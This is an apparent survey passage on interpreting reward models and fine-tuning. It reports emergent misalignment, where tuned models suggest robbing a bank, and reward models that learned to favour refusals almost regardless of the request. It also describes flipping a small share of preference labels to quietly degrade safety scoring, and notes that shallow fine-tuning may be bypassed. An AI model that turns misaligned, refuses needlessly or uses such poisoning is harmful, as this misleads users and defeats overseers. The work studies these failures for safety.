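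The difference also appeared among the highest-scoring answers, which matter most for a chatbot that learns from the scores. Christian and colleagues searched the whole shared vocabulary and found that the ten answers Gemma-based models scored highest included, on average, five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. When the question was about the greatest thing, words about authority and fairness ranked higher in Llama-based models, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity ranked higher in Gemma-based ones. When it was about the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed the same, so they may reflect a tendency to score those words highly whatever the question.

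Christian and colleagues traced the difference between agency and communion back to the language models. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns. The same pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions, so the difference existed before any preference training.

They also worked out what reward would turn one language model into the other. If reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from model $\pi_1$ produced model $\pi_2$, the reward would have to be

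$$\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)},$$

apart from its scale and a constant for each prompt. Very unlikely words can have extreme ratios, so Christian and colleagues multiplied each by the word's average probability under the two models. For the greatest thing ever, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was highest for "Freedom" and, apart from a formatting symbol, lowest for "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, and the gap almost always grew with model size.

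Existing reward models differ in their training data, so the best evidence comes from models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both on the same preference pairs with the same settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. With a second dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. Mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs, and the source of the pairs mattered little.

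Even that amount was not always enough. Reward models that started from Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Two published reward models, one from each of the original families, still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included a term that preserves the model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved the inherited difference. Christian and colleagues' own models all used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Ordinary fine-tuning might therefore remove more of the inherited difference.

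The length example makes this persistence less surprising. Few preference pairs compare an answer about love with one about freedom, so most of the data probably provide little evidence about which should score higher. A developer can look for such gaps by training two reward models on the same pairs, each from a different base model, and having people judge new responses that the reward models rank differently.

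### Harmlessness and refusal

A reward model can also learn a proxy from the preference data. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. One third learned from pairs in which people chose the more helpful response, one third from pairs in which they chose the less harmful one, and one third from both. The differences were large on XSTest, which contains requests that a chatbot should refuse and others that only sound dangerous:

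| Requests | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should refuse | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| Should answer | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |

Each percentage is the share of pairs in which the better response scored higher. Models trained on harmlessness had learned refusal as a proxy for harmlessness, and scored refusals higher almost regardless of the request. Models trained on helpfulness did nearly the opposite.

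Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the neurons responsible by selecting the 10% with the highest average activation on each kind of data. Setting the harmlessness neurons to zero in the harmlessness models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by an average of 12 points. On XSTest, accuracy fell by 27.5 points for requests that a chatbot should refuse and rose by 27.1 points for those it should answer. These opposite changes suggest that many of the neurons raise the score of any refusal, whether or not the request is harmful.

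The helpfulness and harmlessness neurons overlapped by about 50 percent, measured as the number in both groups divided by the number in either. Random selections with the same number of neurons per layer overlapped by 30 percent. In models trained on both kinds of data, removing the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Removing the neurons specific to one group never lowered accuracy by more than 1.2 points. With 50 percent overlap, the shared group is about twice as large as either specific group, which is not enough to explain the whole difference in lost accuracy.

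Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialised model into the mixed one. They scored a test as 1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average score was −0.50 on harmlessness tests, where random neurons averaged 0.38, and −0.04 on helpfulness tests. They conclude that the two objectives compete for the same neurons. The evidence for this is good on harmlessness tests but weak on helpfulness tests, and all the models were small. If most of the conflict is about whether to refuse, training on pairs in which refusing is the wrong choice may help more than using a larger network.

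### Finding the pairs that teach safety

Sparse autoencoders can help to identify which preference pairs taught a reward model a concept. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion weights on about 102,000 pairs concerned with safety. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each model's activations and compared each feature's total activation on chosen responses, $h_i^+$, with its total on rejected ones, $h_i^-$:

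$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C}$$

The constant $C$ prevents rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the most contrasting features for their relevance to safety, and Li and colleagues kept 32 that received the highest rating. In a check on 100 random features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as people more than 80 percent of the time.

They used these features to decide which training labels to reverse, then trained new reward models on the altered data. These are the results for the smaller model with 5 percent of the labels reversed:

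| How the pairs were chosen | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By difference in safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing only 0.5 percent of the labels, on about 500 pairs chosen using the features, lowered the safety score to 83.1. The larger model showed the same pattern. Someone who can alter a small part of a preference dataset could therefore damage the reward model's treatment of safety without affecting its score on ordinary conversation.

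Using the features to clean the data helped much less. Removing the 4 percent of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised the two models' results from 92.3 to 94.2 and from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing different numbers of random pairs also changed the smaller model's score by up to 1.8 points between runs, so confirming these gains would take repeated runs.

The experiment shows that the 32 features are good at identifying influential training pairs. Li and colleagues did not edit the features and measure the reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether the original reward model relied on them. The descriptions of the features are also uncertain. GPT-4o described the top feature as responding to content that promotes harm, but the feature's positive score of 0.59 means that it was more active on the chosen responses. It may respond to any discussion of harm, including refusals.

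### Nineteen labelled scores

Developers can also train a reward model to produce separate, named scores. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, which gives 19 scores for qualities such as honesty, safety and code readability. ArmoRM learns from absolute ratings, which preserve information that pairwise choices discard. For example, two responses rated 1 and 5 get the same pairwise label as two rated 2 and 3.

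ArmoRM starts from an ordinary reward model with 8 billion weights and keeps it frozen. Linear regression fits each score to its ratings, and a small second network then decides from the prompt how much weight each score should get:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,r_i'(x,y)$$

The weights $g_i(x)$ are never negative and add up to 1. The weight on safety might be small for a question about mathematics. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary model of the same size.

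The 19 scores are linear probes, and their labels describe the ratings they learned to predict. The honesty score, for instance, learned from GPT-4's ratings of honesty, so anything that raised those ratings could contribute to it. Wang and colleagues found that most of the scores correlated strongly with verbosity. They corrected each one by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score,

$$r_i'=r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbose}},$$

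and chose $\lambda_i$ to make the correlation zero on a reference dataset. The correction removes the average association there, but the association may return on other data. It also can't distinguish padding from the extra length that a complete answer needs.

RewardBench tests only the combined score, which can be good even if one of its components doesn't measure what its label says. *RM-Bench* (2024) gives some reason to doubt such labels. It examined another model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scores correctness and verbosity separately, and found that the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped considerably in mathematics and code.

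The internal evidence for ArmoRM is inconclusive. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared the direction that raises a model's reward with directions for six concepts, including confidence, hedging and agreement. The cosines ranged from 0.245 to 0.340 in Skywork, a reward model with a single score, and none exceeded 0.080 in ArmoRM. But the analysis averaged ArmoRM's 19 directions by default, so it neither confirms nor refutes individual labels. The concept directions are also questionable, since moving along the confidence direction raised Skywork's reward about as much as moving along the hedging direction.

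A better check would use pairs of responses that people rated differently on one quality and about equally on the others. The score named for that quality should rank the pairs correctly, and do so better than the other 18 scores. In some pairs, the better response should be the shorter one, and none of the pairs should come from ArmoRM's training data.

*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) simplifies the design to an average of five scores, so each contributes a fifth of its value to the total. The arithmetic is easier to follow, but each label still needs the same check.

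### Information bottlenecks

If a reward model contains unwanted features, one possible remedy is to limit how much information can reach its output. An *information bottleneck* adds a penalty for the information that a representation $z$ retains about the input. A common version is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{preference}}+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $q$ is a noisy version of the representation and $p$ is a fixed distribution that contains no information about the input. Training then keeps a detail only if it improves the predicted preferences enough to outweigh the penalty.

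In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla trained sparse autoencoders on the representations just before and just after such a bottleneck. The spurious features they tracked disappeared, but the safety-related features became weaker. Even with the best value of $\beta$, the average RewardBench score was lower than that of a standard reward model.

This trade-off makes sense because the penalty depends on the amount of information, not its meaning. In the length example, length and correctness predict the training choices equally well, so a bottleneck does not favor correctness over length. A bottleneck is better suited to removing details that barely help predict preferences than to removing a proxy that predicts them well.

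Further training can compress a reward model's representations without any explicit penalty. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Llama-based model on a narrow set of preferences reduced the angle between its representations of sound and harmful responses from 27.6 to 3.5 degrees at the token from which it computes its reward. The range of rewards also collapsed. This happened whether the new data favoured harmful responses or merely polite ones, so compression alone does not reveal which responses the model will score highly. A developer who fine-tunes a reward model for one purpose should therefore test it again on others.

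### Rewards made of sparse features

SARM puts a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model, so that every score is a sum of contributions from individual features. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, first trained an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama model, using the last token of each sentence in ordinary web text. They then removed the later layers and attached a linear output to the features:

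$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,z_i(x,y)$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight in the reward. They froze the autoencoder and trained the remaining language model layers and the output weights with the Bradley–Terry loss. The method doesn't need separate ratings for individual qualities.

The weights show which features raised or lowered a score, and editing them changes how much each feature counts. Multiplying one weight by $k$ changes the reward by exactly $(k-1)w_i z_i$, so responses on which the feature is inactive keep their scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the feature that differed most between chosen and rejected responses in a safety dataset. Increasing its weight raised scores on safety data and hardly affected scores on unrelated data. But they reported the distribution of scores, and a general increase doesn't establish that safe responses rank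 above unsafe ones more often than before.

Making the reward model readable did not lower its accuracy. The largest version of SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, compared with 71.8 for the 8-billion-weight Skywork model and 66.5 for ArmoRM. Replacing the trained autoencoder with random weights lowered the score to 68.4, so the trained features helped. But the random version still outperformed ArmoRM, even though its features had no prior meaning. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the features mean what their names suggest.

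GPT-4o named each feature based on passages that activated it. A feature called "Ethical considerations" has a positive weight, but one of its example passages is just a polite offer to answer more questions. Another, called "Derogatory and offensive", has a negative weight and is active on a mild joke about tourists in a bar. These weights might partly reward courteous endings and penalise jokes. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes a feature for procedural language that also responds to common function words.

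Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder's training doesn't guarantee features that match human concepts. In the length example, an autoencoder might learn a single "thorough answer" feature that is active on answers that are both correct and long. Its weight would be easy to read, but changing that weight could not separate the reward for correctness from the reward for length.

An exact sum can also mislead people about which earlier computations matter. In an ordinary reward model, each layer's components add to the last activation, and the final reward is the sum of their contributions. Nadaf compared each component's contribution with the effect of replacing its activations on a chosen response with those from the rejected one. For one pair in Skywork, the last layer's main component contributed 5.60, the most of any, but replacing its activations had almost no effect. Doing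 the same for the corresponding component in the first layer changed the reward by 30.31. Across three pairs per model, the average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. The sample is tiny, and a large effect in the first layer is unsurprising because that layer carries much of the information about the words. Still, these results are good reason to test a component before explaining a reward by its contribution.

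*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves the whole language model unchanged and trains less than 1 percent as many weights as comparable reward models. It selects 128 features that are active more often on good responses than on bad ones, and 128 with the opposite pattern. It then measures each response along the directions of these 256 features and trains a small network to turn the measurements into a score. With about 1,000 labelled examples, it was the most accurate of the methods tested on truthfulness and better than most on safety. But it can only reward concepts that the frozen model already encodes. Its small network can also combine features in complicated ways, so unlike SARM, it has no single weight per feature to read.

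*SteerRM* (2026) instead corrects reward models without retraining them. It creates pairs of responses that differ in format or style, finds the sparse features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them when the model scores new responses. The pairs serve the same purpose as the photographs of one bird on two backgrounds. To look for a length proxy, a developer could write a concise and a padded version of each answer, keeping the content the same, and record which features and scores change.

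## Fine-tune a language model and see which concepts change

A pretrained language model already encodes many concepts. Fine-tuning can add concepts, strengthen or weaken existing ones, or change how much the output depends on them. The mix of these changes depends partly on how much of the desired behaviour the training signal specifies.

### What each training signal specifies

Supervised fine-tuning applies the next-token loss of pretraining to example responses. If the model gives an example token probability $p$, the gradient raises that token's score in proportion to $1-p$. The model therefore changes most on tokens to which it gave low probability. When a worked solution uses an unfamiliar layout, the layout adds to the loss just as the mathematics does, so the model has to learn both.

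DPO compares a chosen response $y^+$ with a rejected one $y^-$:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability for a response to the prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ is that probability before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to the change. Some of what the two responses share, such as an identical opening sentence, cancels, as in reward-model training. DPO has to change only what separates the chosen response from the rejected one, which could as easily be formatting as quality.

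In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses itself. One popular method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$. In its simplest form, it changes the weights in the direction

$$\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_i\mid x).$$

If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. So this kind of training mostly increases how often the model does things it already does sometimes. A right-or-wrong reward also provides at most one bit of information per response, whereas an example answer specifies every token.

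An older method, PPO, estimates the expected reward with a separate network instead of a group average.

### Crosscoders

If researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder on each of two models, the two lists of features don't correspond. A *crosscoder* describes both models with one list. Both models read the same text, and an encoder turns their activations into a single set of feature activations $f_k$. Each feature has one direction for the original model and another for the tuned model, and the crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations from its own directions:

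$$\hat a^{\text{base}}=\sum_k f_k\,d_k^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat a^{\text{tuned}}=\sum_k f_k\,d_k^{\text{tuned}}+b^{\text{tuned}}$$

A feature that helps to rebuild only one model's activations needs a long direction there and almost none in the other model. The *relative norm* measures this:

$$\frac{\lVert d_k^{\text{tuned}}\rVert}{\lVert d_k^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_k^{\text{tuned}}\rVert}$$

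A feature with a norm of 3 in the tuned model and 1 in the base model scores 0.75. A score of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both models. A score near 1 suggests that the feature is new, and a score near 0 suggests that training removed it. Definitions vary, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that gives 0.83 for the same feature.

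Minder and colleagues also found two ways a crosscoder can make a shared feature look new. Both come from the usual sparsity penalty, which sums $f_k(\lVert d_k^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_k^{\text{tuned}}\rVert)$ over all features.

In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty reduces the weaker direction to zero. Suppose a feature with an activation of 1 contributes a vector of length 2 to the tuned model's activations and one of length 0.4 to the base model's. For a contribution of length $a$, training sets the direction's length $n$ to minimise $(a-n)^2+\beta n$. With $\beta=1$, the best $n$ is $a-0.5$, or zero if $a$ is below 0.5. The two directions get lengths of 1.5 and 0, so the relative norm is 1 when it should be $2/2.4 \approx 0.83$.

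In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two features, one for each model. The penalty only adds up the lengths, so it is the same as for a single shared feature.

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. An ordinary crosscoder classified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed a check for these two faults. A new crosscoder dropped the penalty and kept only a limited number of the most active features, so that splitting a concept uses up two of those places. They then took the 3,176 features with the highest scores in the new crosscoder and added each half separately to the base model's activations. Near the start of a response, the higher-scoring half closed 50 percent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the lower-scoring half 6 percent. Many of the chat-specific features concerned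 refusals, false statements by the user, or questions about the model's own experiences.

The improved crosscoder still can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs, so a high relative norm is a reason to investigate a feature but doesn't prove that fine-tuning created it.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning on the same problems

The most direct comparison of the two training signals comes from Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*. They trained two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one version to imitate correct worked solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and the other by GRPO, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The table gives accuracy in percent on three mathematics tests, followed by tests that mostly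 cover science, medicine and common sense.

| Test | Qwen3-4B: base | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B: base | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME24 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AIME25 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
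| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| HeadQA | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |
| SciQ | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

Outside mathematics, much of the difference arises because imitation damaged abilities that reinforcement learning mostly preserved. Qwen2.5-7B lost 47.5 points on CommonsenseQA after imitation and 1.5 after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B's large gain on the same test after reinforcement learning may reflect better handling of the question format rather than better common sense, since its base model scored about as well as guessing among five options.

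Crosscoders for each tuned model and its base showed a similar contrast. Most features had a relative norm near 0.5 under both methods. After imitation, many features scored above 0.8 and some approached 1, while others fell towards 0. After reinforcement learning, few features reached either extreme. A crosscoder that covered the base model and both tuned versions together gave the same pattern, as did repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Reinforcement learning thus seems to have worked mainly by changing the strength of features the base model already had.

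Shi and colleagues also report that the most distinctive features settled early under imitation but kept changing under reinforcement learning. This evidence is weaker because they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint and, as they note, features from separately trained crosscoders need not correspond.

The comparison has three other limits. Both versions trained on the same problems, but only the imitation version trained on Qwen3-32B's solutions, so some of its specialised features may reflect that model's writing style. Imitation also used a learning rate 50 times as high, which could by itself produce larger changes. The crosscoders used the kind of penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise. That flaw affects both methods, so it probably doesn't explain the whole contrast, but it makes the number of new features unreliable. A better test would match the two methods on learning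 rate or total change in the weights, and also train the model to imitate its own correct answers.

### Switching the useful features off and on

To find features that might explain the broader gains, Shi and colleagues selected questions that the reinforcement-learning model got right and the base model got wrong. They looked for features that were much more active in the tuned model on these questions, and kept those that appeared in all five non-mathematical tests. This left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

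Setting these features to zero in the tuned models made them fail on 14.0 to 46.2 percent of the selected questions, depending on the model and the test. Setting them to a high value in the base models made them succeed on 12.5 to 55.6 percent. On two tests not used in the selection, the same edits lowered accuracy by 11.8 to 24.5 points in the tuned models and raised it by 23.3 to 32.9 points in the base models.

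These results are less impressive than they look, because the selected questions let each model's score move in only one direction. The tuned model started with every question right and the base model with every question wrong, so any disturbance could only lower the tuned model's score or raise the base model's. Random guessing would get 25 percent right on LogiQA, which has four options, and the gains there were 23.3 and 24.0 points. It would get 50 percent right on PIQA, which has two options, and the gains there were 28.2 and 32.9 points. Shi and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen features. The features clearly affect the answers, but this experiment doesn't establish that they carry a general reasoning ability.

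### Six preference methods

If reinforcement learning always preserved representations, its variants should have similar effects. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, tested this on three models with 3 to 4 billion weights that were already able to follow instructions. They fine-tuned each with PPO, GRPO, DPO and three relatives of DPO: SimPO, which doesn't need the original model for reference; ORPO, which adds a preference term to imitation; and KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad. A linear probe then had to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. These are its accuracies at the best layer:

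| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| GRPO | 81.8% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| DPO | 76.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% |
| SimPO | 76.6% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| ORPO | 76.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% |
| KTO | 92.2% | 95.8% | 97.0% |

PPO and GRPO are both reinforcement learning methods, but PPO left the probe's accuracy almost unchanged while GRPO raised it by 5 to 10 points. The effects of DPO and ORPO also depended on the model. So knowing a method's family isn't enough to predict how it will affect a concept.

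Crosscoder analysis suggested that the two drops in accuracy had different causes. DPO had changed the directions of many shared features, while ORPO had weakened many of them. A change in direction doesn't fully explain the DPO drop, because rotating the whole representation would make no difference to a newly trained probe. The features must have changed direction in different ways and begun to interfere with each other. ORPO had damaged the models more generally, and Llama's score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12 out of ten. DPO raised Llama's score slightly, to 6.45, even though the model's preferences had become harder to read.

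The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. The methods used different versions of the preference dataset, and Sinha and colleagues appear to have trained each probe on the matching version. KTO's version contains separate labelled responses instead of pairs, so its probe may have had an easier task. ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's. All the methods trained only small additions to the weights. None of the experiments tested whether the models relied on the preferences the probes detected.

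### Style features in preference optimisation

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, did test reliance, using a setup that makes the learned changes easy to read. They froze two Gemma 2 models and trained a small network, called an adapter, to raise or lower sparse autoencoder features at one layer. Training could therefore lower the loss only by changing features that already had descriptions. The loss was SimPO's:

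$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi(y^-\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Dividing by the number of tokens, $|y|$, keeps long responses from scoring lower merely because their token probabilities multiply to a smaller number. The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's.

A language model sorted the features by their descriptions. The share of active features that concerned formatting and style rose by 155 percent in the 2-billion-weight model and by 256 percent in the 9-billion-weight model. The share that concerned matters such as honesty and safety fell by 44 and 54 percent. Ferrao and colleagues then cancelled the adapter's changes to one group at a time and measured the loss:

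| Changes cancelled | Loss, 2 billion weights | Loss, 9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Honesty, safety and similar | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both | 5.45 | 4.10 |

The adapter relied mainly on style to satisfy the preferences. When Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters that could not use style features, scores on a truthfulness test rose from 56.1 to 60.1 percent in the smaller model and from 62.1 to 62.8 percent in the larger one. Style is a plausible proxy in ordinary preference training too, since reward models have similar weaknesses.

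The result may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning, because the adapter ruined the models' writing. The larger model's win rate on open-ended answers fell from 34.7 to 0.2 percent, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.7 percent to zero. A published version of the same model, fully fine-tuned with SimPO, had a similar loss (2.74) but scored 77.8 percent on the mathematics. The two methods thus found very different solutions to nearly the same objective. The experiment is good evidence that the preference loss can reward style heavily, but it doesn't reliably show which features ordinary fine-tuning changes.

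### A tool-use feature

The changes from reinforcement learning are sometimes concentrated in very few features. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools, such as a function that splits a list. The study used a crosscoder that reserves some features for this tuned model and some for the model before that training. Strengthening one feature reserved for the tuned model raised the share of prompts on which that model named a correct tool by 65 percentage points. The test used only 40 prompts, so the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 48 to 82 points.

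The number of features depends on the method. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest gain was 70 points, from 33 features, although two features were enough for a gain of 57.5 points. The reserved feature isn't evidence that tool use was new, because the design prevents the base model from using it. The feature responded to the markers and standard fields that surround a tool call, so it may control when the model starts a call more than how it chooses a tool. In one example, the model asked for clarification before the edit and wrote a well-formed call after it.

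The base model may already have had part of the ability to call tools. When Shportko and colleagues replaced its activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, it named a correct tool on 6.8 percent of prompts on average, up from zero, but never in the required format. They describe their edits as changing the model's propensity to call tools, and do not claim that the base model lacked the ability. This is consistent with how GRPO works, since it can only strengthen behaviour that occasionally earns a reward.

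### Partisanship before and after alignment

When fine-tuning suppresses a behaviour, the concept behind it may remain in the network. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the Instruct version, which Meta fine-tuned for conversation. Meta used supervised fine-tuning, selection of the best sampled responses, and DPO, but no reinforcement learning.

In earlier work, Tam trained a linear probe on the Instruct model's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Given one tweet from each party, the probe scored the Republican one higher 93.5 percent of the time, so the model still encoded partisanship after fine-tuning.

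The two versions generated very different text. Given the opening "Medicare for All would", the base model's continuation described the policy as a disaster, while the Instruct model's was neutral. Across 84 such openings, probe scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 for the base model but only from −0.01 to 0.39 for the Instruct model. Tam also trained a sparse autoencoder and identified five features with recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. These features activated on some openings in the base model but on none in the Instruct model.

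Tam then added the directions of two political features to both models' activations. The base model's text shifted to match the features. With the Biden feature, for example, it produced text calling federal diversity programmes "a joke". The Instruct model still produced balanced descriptions. In the earlier work, however, pushing the Instruct model along the whole partisan direction did change its text, sometimes reversing the text's position on an issue.

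Tam concludes that alignment training cut the connection between partisan features and the output without removing the features. The evidence that the information survived is good, but "cut" is probably too strong. At the highest strength tested, the two political features moved the partisan score by 1.28 and 1.46, while the full direction moved it by 12. Training may have only weakened the connection, so that changing the output takes a larger intervention.

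The narrower range of scores is also hard to interpret. The probe came from the Instruct model, so it may not measure partisanship in the base model. The Instruct model also used fewer features across all the openings (244, compared with 706 for the base model), so the narrowing may reflect a uniform style of answering rather than politics. The Instruct model's average score was slightly Republican, although its text was neutral. The feature that contributed most was active on formal, numbered writing, which was more common in the Republican tweets.

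Tam cites similar findings on toxicity, where preference training bypassed a capability without removing it. Minder and colleagues found that the difference between the base and chat versions of Gemma was more than three times as large over the first few tokens of a response as over the whole response. This may help explain why changes from fine-tuning can be shallow. If fine-tuning mainly changes how a response begins, a prompt that gets past the usual opening may recover the old behaviour.

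A developer can test whether fine-tuning masked a concept or removed it by training a new probe on the tuned model and then strengthening the concept's direction over a range of values. If the probe detects the concept and strengthening its direction still steers the output, the concept has been masked. If neither test finds it, the concept may be gone, or the tests may have missed it.

### Emergent misalignment

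Fine-tuning can also strengthen a concept much broader than anything in the fine-tuning examples. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset had 6,000 requests with incorrect answers, and a matching dataset had correct ones. Only the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment. After GPT-4o was trained on bad advice about car maintenance, its suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank.

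Fine-tuning might strengthen a broad concept more than narrow ones because more of the examples contribute to it. Suppose the 6,000 examples cover 100 topics equally. The network has one feature that makes harmful answers more likely on every topic, and 100 features that each do so on a single topic, all with the same effect. In the first gradient step on the full dataset, all 6,000 examples strengthen the broad feature, but only 60 strengthen each narrow one. The broad feature then supplies 100/101, or about 99 percent, of the change on each topic. It also affects topics that the examples don't cover. A real model's features are not this tidy, but bad advice about brakes could similarly strengthen something like a villainous character, if pretraining had already formed one.

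Wang and colleagues found evidence of such a character. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text, then looked for features that became more active after training on incorrect answers. Of the 1,000 most promising, they kept the ten that most affected misalignment. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

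The effect also occurs without imitation. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. It became misaligned too, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". The grader's single number per response contains far less information than an example answer, which suggests that the reward strengthened a character the model already represented. With reinforcement learning, but not with supervised fine-tuning, the effect was stronger in a version without safety training. Reinforcement learning may depend more on the starting model because that model writes the responses used for training.

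A persona can also be easy to reverse. About 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that followed training on insecure code. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that the feature that had weakened most in misaligned models was most active on explanatory, instructional text. Strengthening it brought misalignment below 1 percent in every misaligned model tested, without making the answers incoherent. Fine-tuning had therefore weakened a helpful persona as well as strengthening a harmful one.

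### Replications and limits

Similar persona features appear in models other than GPT-4o. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) found them in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, including features for villains and for gaslighting. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended this work to four models and three kinds of bad advice. After training on bad advice, the models gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions between 16.7 and 35 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent after training on good advice.

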